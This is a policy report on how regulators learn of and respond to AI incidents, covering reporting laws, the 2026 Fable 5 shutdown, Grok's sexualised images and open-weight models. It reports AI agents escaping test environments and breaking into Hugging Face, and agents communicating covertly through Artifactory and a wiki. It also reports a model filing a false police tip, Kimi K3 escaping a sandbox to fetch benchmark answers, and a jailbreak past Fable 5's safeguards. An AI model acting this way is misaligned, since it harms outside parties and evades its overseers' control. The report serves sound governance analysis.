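The publishers got access to far fewer conversations than OpenAI had to preserve. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026, nearly eight months after Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve the logs.

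A regulator could learn from this case that a court can quickly order records preserved, but that agreeing on who may read them takes much longer. A sample of those records with identifying details removed would be little use for finding dangerous users, but it could give a good estimate of how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles, which is closer to what the publishers wanted.

### What incident laws require

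An incident law obliges a developer to report an event without waiting for a question. The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
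- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, specifies how many days count as "undue delay". It also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition does not mention. After the initial report, a developer sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

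California's SB 53 covers fewer events. It defines a "critical safety incident" as theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury; loss of control of a model that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single event, of certain kinds, causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows California's definitions but has a shorter reporting deadline.

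| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice, models with systemic risk | The provider, to the AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | When the provider becomes aware that its model was involved |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider, to a national authority | 15 days as a rule; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread harms | When the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident |
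| California SB 53 | The developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | When the developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred |

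EU lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) in *Regulating AI Agents*. They argue more generally that rules that rely on providers to disclose information work poorly when several companies share responsibility for one system. A model's developer may never hear that a customer's product has hurt someone, and the customer may not be able to tell whether the model or its own software was at fault.

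None of these laws would have prompted a warning about Van Rootselaar in June 2025, because no incident had yet occurred. Even after the killings, California's definition would probably not have applied, because eight deaths is well below 50 and nobody had lost control of the model. Under the EU's code, OpenAI would have had ten days to report if it had reason to think that ChatGPT had indirectly contributed to the deaths. Such a report, filed after the deaths, could help prevent only later attacks.

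### Two incidents against the clock

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew who was responsible. The company disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed its models' role on 21 July.

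Brando Benifei, who helped to steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. His complaint does not establish that OpenAI missed a deadline. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI recognised its models' involvement on 16 July:

| Law | Hugging Face break-in | Date due |
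|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Probably a serious cybersecurity breach | 21 July |
| California SB 53 | Reportable only if the models deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk | 31 July |
| New York RAISE Act | Not yet in force; otherwise much the same test as California's | 19 July |

On that assumption, OpenAI could have filed a report with the AI Office on the day it told the public and still been on time. If it had known by 13 July, the report would have been due on 18 July. The deadline depends on when OpenAI knew, and the evidence of that is inside the company. The Commission could not have fined OpenAI at that point, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

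Whether the duty applied is also uncertain. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers internal models, so the unreleased research model that did most of the work may fall outside it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was on general sale by then, which gives the AI Office a stronger argument that the duty applied. In California, OpenAI could argue that evading a test environment is not deception, or that it happened during a test. A prosecutor could reply that the test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an escape.

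OpenAI's technical report on the break-in describes earlier signs of trouble. In May the agents used Artifactory, a software storage system, to communicate with one another in ways OpenAI did not expect. In early July they compromised the system and caused an outage. Neither event appears to have harmed an outsider, so probably no law required OpenAI to report them. But a regulator who heard about them could have asked about the test environment before the models got out. OpenAI also says in the report that the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the later activity as unsafe, so it had been watching its most capable model less closely than the versions it sold.

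In the second, much smaller incident, also in July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic described the incident publicly on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other cases in which Claude had acted on real websites during tests and internal work. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

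The tip, which landed in a spam folder, would not normally have been reportable under any of these laws, because it involved no death, infrastructure failure or catastrophe. Even if it had been reportable, the developer would not have missed a deadline by failing to notice it for two months, because each deadline runs from when the developer finds out. A developer with poor monitoring can therefore meet the deadlines while its regulator learns almost nothing. The code of practice partly addresses this, because its signatories are expected to look for incidents as well as report them.

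A short reporting deadline therefore does little unless the host also has a duty to look for incidents. A rule could also require the host to report near misses and unauthorised actions on outside systems, perhaps in a monthly summary so that each spam message would not need its own report. Officials would then have learned of both the Artifactory outage and the Philadelphia tip.

### What recorded incidents show

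Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz compared real incidents with the duties that such laws create in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (May 2026). They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms, and kept 480 after removing incidents from before 2020, deliberate misuse, scams, copyright disputes and other cases that did not fit. They then used software to search the reports and their metadata for signs that companies had followed provisions of the EU AI Act, EU data protection law and a voluntary US framework for managing AI risk.

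| Sign the researchers looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Monitoring after release, as in the EU AI Act | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
| A report to the authorities, as in the EU AI Act | No evidence in 82.9% of the incidents to which the duty would apply |
| Recall, suspension or removal of the system | Present in 57.5% |
| Detection by the organisation's own monitoring | 24 incidents, or 5% |

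The paper calls missing evidence of monitoring "non-compliance", but this is not a legal finding. The EU's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply, and many of the incidents happened outside Europe. Developers also send incident reports to authorities rather than to newspapers, so a company could have reported an event properly without the report appearing in the database.

In the paper, 87.5% of incidents found by internal monitoring showed full or partial compliance with the EU's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the others. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that the first group contains only 24 incidents and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general. A more basic problem is that the software treated how an incident was detected as one sign of monitoring, so internally detected incidents were bound to score well. The gap is therefore weak evidence that monitoring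 makes companies follow other rules.

Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits brought to light 95% of the incidents in the public database. The true share is probably lower, because a public database will contain few problems that a company found and fixed quietly. But those are also the problems a regulator is least likely to hear about unless the law requires a report.

### Threat reports, complaints and whistleblowers

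Developers already publish some of what they find. Anthropic's September report on misuse gave account numbers, methods and the names of the companies it accused, in more detail than most laws would require. These reports help other hosts recognise the same attackers, and officials can use them to start a formal information request. But the company decides what to publish and has little reason to include a case it handled badly. OpenAI's decision not to refer Van Rootselaar, for example, became public through the press.

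Outsiders can take problems to the AI Office directly. 高 describes a complaints tool through which any person or organisation can report a suspected breach within the office's exclusive remit. Companies that build on a general-purpose model have a separate channel for when they think its provider has fallen short on documentation, copyright or cybersecurity. These companies are well placed to notice a change in a model because they use it all day. An ordinary user can report only their own conversations, and a victim may not know that a model was involved. Hugging Face did not know this when it called the police.

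Complaints about high-risk systems will mostly go to national authorities, which are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight EU member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point.

Employees know things that outsiders could not put in a complaint. About a dozen people at OpenAI reportedly took part in the June 2025 debate about whether to call the Canadian police, but the whistleblower rules would not have been much help to any who disagreed with the outcome. California protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of SB 53, and a single violent user is neither a catastrophic risk nor a violation. The AI Office's channel is for reporting breaches of EU law, and it is doubtful that declining to call the police would be one. Lawmakers designed both schemes for staff who think their employer is breaking AI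 law, so neither suits a reviewer who has read something frightening and been told that it does not meet the threshold for calling the police.

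## Ordering a model changed or withdrawn

When an authority hears of a serious problem, it may want to order the model changed or withdrawn. How quickly the companies serving the model can comply depends on which part of the service the order concerns.

### What an order can reach

Some of the times below come from cases in 2025 and 2026. The others are rough estimates.

| What changes | Who has to act | Time needed | What remains |
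|---|---|---|---|
| One customer's account | Host | Minutes | The customer's other accounts |
| System prompt | Host or deployer | Hours | Abilities that a jailbreak can still reach |
| Setting of an existing filter | Host | Hours | Requests the filter does not recognise |
| A new filter | Usually the developer | 18 days or less for Claude Fable 5 | Variants of the blocked technique |
| A feature, such as image editing | Host or deployer | Hours to days | The same ability in other products |
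| Return to an earlier version | Developer and every host | Days (OpenAI began to roll back GPT-4o after three) | The withdrawn weights, in storage |
| All access to a model | Developer, every host and every deployer | Hours for Fable 5 | The weights on the companies' machines |
| Retrained weights | Developer | Weeks or months | Copies of the old weights |
| Deletion of the weights | Everyone who has a copy | Minutes per copy | Copies that nobody declared |

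A rushed change to a system prompt can make a model worse. Anthropic spent weeks testing an instruction to keep replies short, and it still made Claude worse. A company that has to rewrite a system prompt by the evening can do far less testing.

Deleting the weights would be the most thorough remedy, but it is hard to verify. An inspector could watch a company erase a 200-gigabyte file without learning whether another copy exists. The two best-known interventions of 2026, against Claude and Grok's image tools, both dealt with access and filters instead.

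### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June, along with the less restricted Mythos 5. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified software flaws. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites press reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials that Thursday.

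At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such a letter privately notifies a company that it now needs an export licence for something it could previously do without one. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to limit sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

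From then on, Anthropic needed a licence before it gave any foreign national access to either model. This covered people abroad, people in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, and some of Anthropic's employees. The requirement did not apply to Americans, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The companies' status notices show how the shutdown spread. Copies appear in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) and *Notion incident* (2026).

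| Time (UTC) | Time since the letter | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, 21:21 | | Anthropic receives the letter |
| 13 June, 00:50 | 3 h 29 min | Anthropic posts a notice of the suspension |
| 13 June, 01:26 | 4 h 5 min | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions |
| 13 June, 03:04 | 5 h 43 min | Notion, which makes a workplace app, announces that it has disabled Fable 5 |
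| 1 July, 22:08 | 19 days | Notion marks the incident as resolved |

The companies may have cut off access a little before they announced it. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model.

The government wrote only to Anthropic, which had to ask AWS to act because AWS runs the models on Amazon Bedrock. If AWS had refused, officials would probably have had to send a second letter. GitHub suspended Fable 5 in its Copilot programming assistant the same day (GitHub, 2026).

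Notion moved its customers' automated agents from Fable 5 to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The agents could keep working, but with a model their owners had not chosen and perhaps had not tested for the job. An authority that withdraws a model should expect much of the model's work to move to another one within hours.

### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic disputed the order the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known flaws, and it found that other public models could discover them without any bypass. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything.

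Anthropic later tested its claim about other models. In one case in Amazon's report, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but Anthropic did not mention this code in its first statement. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

The government's side comes mostly from individual officials and allies, whose accounts differ. David Sacks, the former White House AI "czar", wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Senior officials told Politico the order was a last resort after hours of calls. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but could not establish the basis for it. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company.

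Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, an account that Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* repeats. That concern had little to do with Amazon's finding, and a better filter would not have addressed it.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he attributed such assessments to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements may be true, since strong safeguards can still have a gap, but they leave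 it unclear what the evaluation found.

Anthropic's tests suggest that Amazon's demonstration gave an attacker nothing new, but they do not show what the same technique could have obtained from Fable 5 against a harder target, where weaker models would have failed. Anthropic says the technique reached only the filters' safety margin, where requests are probably harmless. An outsider would need Amazon's report and time to test the model to check this.

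The two sides also had no common scale for judging a jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It asks four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take a user beyond what existing tools can do?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily could somebody else obtain it?

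On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two. If officials had shared the suspicion about a Chinese group, it would have counted under the last. The scale would be useful to a regulator, but its authors sell the models it rates, so officials would want to do their own scoring.

### How the order ended

Anthropic fixed the problem with a new classifier, trained in consultation with the government. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. The figure applies only to that technique, so the classifier might block a variant less often.

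Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on a list attached to his letter and for foreign employees of those organisations and Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This was practical because Anthropic could check organisations against a list much more easily than it could check every user's nationality.

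On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining controls. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. He wrote publicly that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

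Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports a test confirming that the model was back on Amazon's service the same day. The shutdown lasted less than three weeks, but Anthropic's commitments have no stated end and cover models it has not yet built. Its competitors made no such commitments under these letters.

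### Export law as an off switch

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that an export order might control:

| Target | Whom the control reaches | Fit with export law |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who could obtain them, but not ordinary users, since the weights never leave the host's servers | Good |
| Dangerous outputs, such as attack code | Foreign users who receive them | Arguable |
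| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Doubtful |

Lutnick's letter covered all foreign use, where the legal case is weakest. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules treat a "release" of technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A release has traditionally meant handing over the technology itself, such as source code. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights.

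The rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export of this kind, even though programmers can, with difficulty, work backwards from the program to something like its source code. This weakens an argument the Commerce Department could make, that access to a model amounts to release because users can extract its abilities by distillation.

The order was also much broader than one of the rules behind it. That rule concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, whereas the order applied worldwide, including to civilians such as a British nurse. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the worry about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using it to justify a worldwide restriction. A customer with employees in Canada sued on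 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never have to decide the question.

Critics also objected to the procedure. Transformer agrees that governments should be able to stop dangerous models, but calls this order arbitrary because it came after release and rested on no agreed threshold. Kessler confirmed that the order did not need approval from the other departments that normally review export licences. At the House hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policy is now issued in private letters to single companies. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might tell the government less in future.

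Some suspected that the order came from a grudge, since Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon for months over military uses of Claude. Sacks denied any connection. An official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level, which would explain why only Anthropic received a letter. Others thought the company had brought the order on itself. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus as saying that a firm that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

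The motive remains unclear from the public evidence, but the power officials used was poorly suited to the problem. They wanted a filter repaired, and export law let them demand only a licence, so they cut off every customer until Anthropic made the repair. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they bypass the voluntary testing scheme.

French and British politicians complained that their hospitals, companies and researchers had lost a tool overnight because of a decision in Washington. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity, describing it as infrastructure that its foreign owners can unplug.

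Congress has considered a more direct power. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. The bill would let the cybersecurity agency CISA order developers to install ways to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems, according to a CyberScoop opinion piece whose writer doubts that the problem is so simple. Anthropic evidently had such a switch for its public models, so the bill might matter more for agents that a developer runs internally. CISA would also need staff to use the power well, but Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third.

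### The EU's power to restrict or recall

EU law would have suited Amazon's finding better, because it covers filters as well as access. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a provider do any of the following:

- comply with its general duties, such as those on documentation and copyright
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU
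- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it

These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. The article sets no separate test for a recall, although a court would probably expect the Commission to explain why a milder measure was not enough.

The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Anthropic's promises to Lutnick were similar in substance, but in the EU a formal decision would set out the commitments, and the Commission could reopen a closed case under its procedural rules if the provider broke them.

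If Amazon had taken its report to the AI Office after the Commission's powers began in August, the Office would probably have used the power to reduce a risk, because a jailbreak does not by itself breach the duties on documentation or copyright. The Office would have had to consult the AI Board, obtain access to the model and evaluate it before requesting a better classifier. This could have taken months, while Fable 5 remained on sale.

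The procedural rules also let the European Commission act faster in urgent cases. It can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It must also find, at first sight, that the provider has infringed the Act, so a developer that followed every EU rule and still released a dangerous model might escape these measures. Lutnick, by contrast, did not have to find that Anthropic had broken any law. A provider could also challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures, because it appears in the procedural rules and not in Article 93.

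An EU restriction would apply to the EU market, so hosts would have to separate users by location, not nationality. They already do this, imperfectly, with internet addresses and billing details, so people in the EU might lose access to a model that stayed available elsewhere. But the restriction would not stop someone outside the EU from using the model to attack a European hospital.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission first mentioned recalls in connection with particular incidents on 11 September 2026. A journalist asked about OpenAI's agents, which had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could evaluate models, demand that providers reduce risks and, in extreme cases,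 restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable.

Withdrawing the model might not have helped in that case, because the agents belonged to OpenAI, which could keep running a model after its European customers had lost it. The power to demand risk reduction would be more useful, since it could cover how a company contains its own agents. The evidence for an evaluation may also be growing, because by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

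### Grok's public images

Authorities could more easily gather evidence against Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because they could see the harm by opening the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, mostly women, and it posted the results as public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children.

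| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | European Commission | Ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok |
| 9 January | X | Limited image requests in public replies to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | Opened an investigation into X |
| 14 January | X | Announced a block on editing real people into revealing clothes, for all users |
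| 16 January | California's attorney general | Sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act |

None of these authorities needed a law about AI models. The Commission used its rules for large online platforms, because its powers under the AI Act would not begin for months, and Ofcom used the UK's Online Safety Act. X and xAI, which had the same owner, controlled the model, the filters and the platform where the images appeared, so no cloud company or reseller had to cooperate. The companies changed the feature within two weeks of the first public outcry, before any of the investigations had finished.

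By late January, the changes had largely stopped Grok's public account from posting sexualised images, but the chatbot still made them for individual users. Reuters reporters tested it in mid-January with photographs of themselves and one another. It made sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts, often after they had told it that the person pictured did not consent. In late January it did so for 29 of 43 prompts.

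A regulator who watched only the public feed would have thought the problem mostly solved. The reporters had to pose as ordinary customers to find out that it wasn't, and an official could do the same. Indonesia and Malaysia had restored access by early February, after assurances from X.

### Stopping a training run instead

An order to stop a training run would involve far fewer people. The hypothetical model trains for 12 weeks on one company's chips, so an authority could write to that company, and no reseller or customer would have to act. If the run stopped in week six, there would be no finished model for anyone to jailbreak, steal or copy. But the developer could save the half-trained weights and resume later, so someone would have to keep checking that training had not restarted on those chips.

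The authority would also have much weaker evidence. In week six it might know how much compute the run had used, how the developer had designed the model and what earlier models could do. Nobody could have reported Amazon's bypass at that stage, because it concerned filters that protect the finished product. Grok's case depended even less on training. The images spread because X let anyone request them in public, a decision no compute estimate would have predicted.

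A mistaken order also harms different people depending on whether it stops a deployed model or a training run. When the government shut down Fable 5, which Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, the model was unavailable for 19 days. Most of those people could use an older Claude model in the meantime, and Anthropic restored Fable quickly once the controls ended. Stopping the training run would have inconvenienced only Anthropic at first. But the same run also produced Mythos 5, so the organisations that use Mythos to defend computer systems would never have had it, and they wouldn't have known what they had missed.

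Acting early is better when the harm cannot be undone. Fable 5 was available for three days before the order, and shutting it down could not take back answers users had already collected. If someone had stolen the weights, switching off Anthropic's service would have cut off its users, but the thief could still have run the model.

The powers used in 2026 would be poorly suited to halting a training run. The Commission may learn of a large run before it begins, but Article 93 mostly concerns models on the market, and an evaluation needs a model to test. American export controls might come closer to halting a run. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights would shut foreign researchers out of their own laboratories, and a developer that depended on them might have to slow or suspend its training. Officials would then be stopping a run because of who worked on it, with little evidence about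 the model itself.

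## Downloaded, on-device and encrypted use

When the US government ordered Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, Anthropic could comply because it and a few other companies ran every authorised copy. A similar order would achieve much less if anyone could download the weights, if the model ran on the user's phone or laptop, or if the host had built its service so that its staff could not read requests. In all three cases the developer does not see how people use the model, so a regulator cannot find out by asking the developer.

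### The strongest downloadable models

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face for anyone to download in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives the model's score on a test of programming agents as 65.7%, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) notes that only Opus 5.5 scored higher on a broader index from the testing company Artificial Analysis when Moonshot launched the model in October.

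Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open and closed models in days. For each open model, he counted from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the gap grows until somebody releases a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

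Ergo's score matches Claude Fable 5's. By this measure, anyone could download a model with Fable 5's general ability less than six months after the government had forced Fable 5 off the market. Amazon published Ergo, and its researchers had reported the bypass that led to the government's order.

Estimates differ on whether open models are further behind in hacking, the skill that worried officials in June, than they are in general. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks and simulated attacks against whole networks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. CAISI, the US government's testing body, examined the same model in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and the research organisation Epoch AI keeps a running comparison in *Open-weight models*.

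| Who measured | What | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Average of the best | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
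| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI calls this lag a preparation time, a few months in which defenders who can use the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download similar models. In AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. AISI warns that its 2026 result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking skill that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% and Mythos Preview at 57% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws in Google's Chrome browser.

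All these comparisons use closed models that the public or a government tester could access. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so their true lead is probably longer.

### What goes with the download

The developer of a closed model can close an account, tighten a filter or withdraw the model. According to AISI, these options are permanently lost once the weights are public. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, drew scrutiny in August 2026 when it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot had published the weights in July, so although it could release a better model, it could not fix the copies people already had.

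Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but this training is part of the weights, and anyone who has the weights can train the model further and often easily undo it. CAISI did not test any model altered in this way and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. Even without such changes, the model refused none of ten exploit development tasks, although it refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models did.

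Moonshot tried something more durable with K3.1 Pro, removing material about cyberattacks from the training data before it released the weights. It then compared the result with a version trained on everything, using its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
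| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts lowered the model's score by less than ten percentage points, and it still scored more than twice as high as its predecessor. General training in programming presumably teaches much of what an attacker needs. A determined user could also train the model on the missing material, or download DeepSeek's model instead. The figures come from Moonshot, but the company had no obvious reason to publish a result that makes its precaution look so weak.

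Ansari distinguishes controls inside the model, which further training removes, from controls on the platform that runs it, which can remain in place. A host that serves an altered model can still check its customers, filter the model's answers and keep logs. How much oversight a regulator loses therefore depends on where people run these models.

### Who runs downloaded models

Few people have the equipment to run Kimi K3 themselves. It has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜. At 4 bits each, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, so holding them would require at least 18 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips.

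Most users therefore need a host. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after launching K3 in July because it had run out of computing capacity. When the weights came out on 27 July, Fireworks AI, Together AI, Baseten, DigitalOcean and other hosting companies quickly announced that they were serving the model. An American who used K3 through one of these hosts left records with an American company rather than with Moonshot.

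Some figures on hosted use come from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models. In August 2026, eight of its ten busiest models by volume of text had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). OpenRouter's customers probably care more than most about price and switching models, so these shares are weak evidence about the whole market.

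Private use is much harder to count. Hugging Face publishes download totals, but one download can serve a million users, and an automated system may fetch the same file every day. In a survey of software developers cited by Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Projects with open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production.

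When other companies host copies of a model, a regulator can still request documents, order a host to add a filter or demand that it stop offering the model. But the regulator has to write to a dozen hosts instead of one developer, and some may be abroad. If a company runs a copy on its own servers, the regulator would first have to learn that the copy exists.

Testing, however, is easier when the weights can be downloaded. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on servers it rented, without asking the developer for anything. It knew exactly which weights it was testing, and the developer could not see the questions or adjust the model in response. The AI Office needs formal powers to get similar access to Claude or ChatGPT.

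A test can affect the release of a model's weights only if it happens before the release. Moonshot offered both K3 and K3.1 Pro through its own service for about 12 days before it published the weights. British and American officials jointly tested K3's hacking skills during that interval, as reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Neither government had authority over Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, but a developer or its own government could use such an interval to decide against publishing the weights.

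### Whether expensive answers make open weights less important

Anyone who runs a model from stolen or open weights still has to pay for inference. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* therefore argued in February 2025 that open weights would matter less if models came to depend on heavy computation for each answer. By October, Ord had softened this to "somewhat" less, with an exception, as for stolen weights, for misuse that needs only a few good answers.

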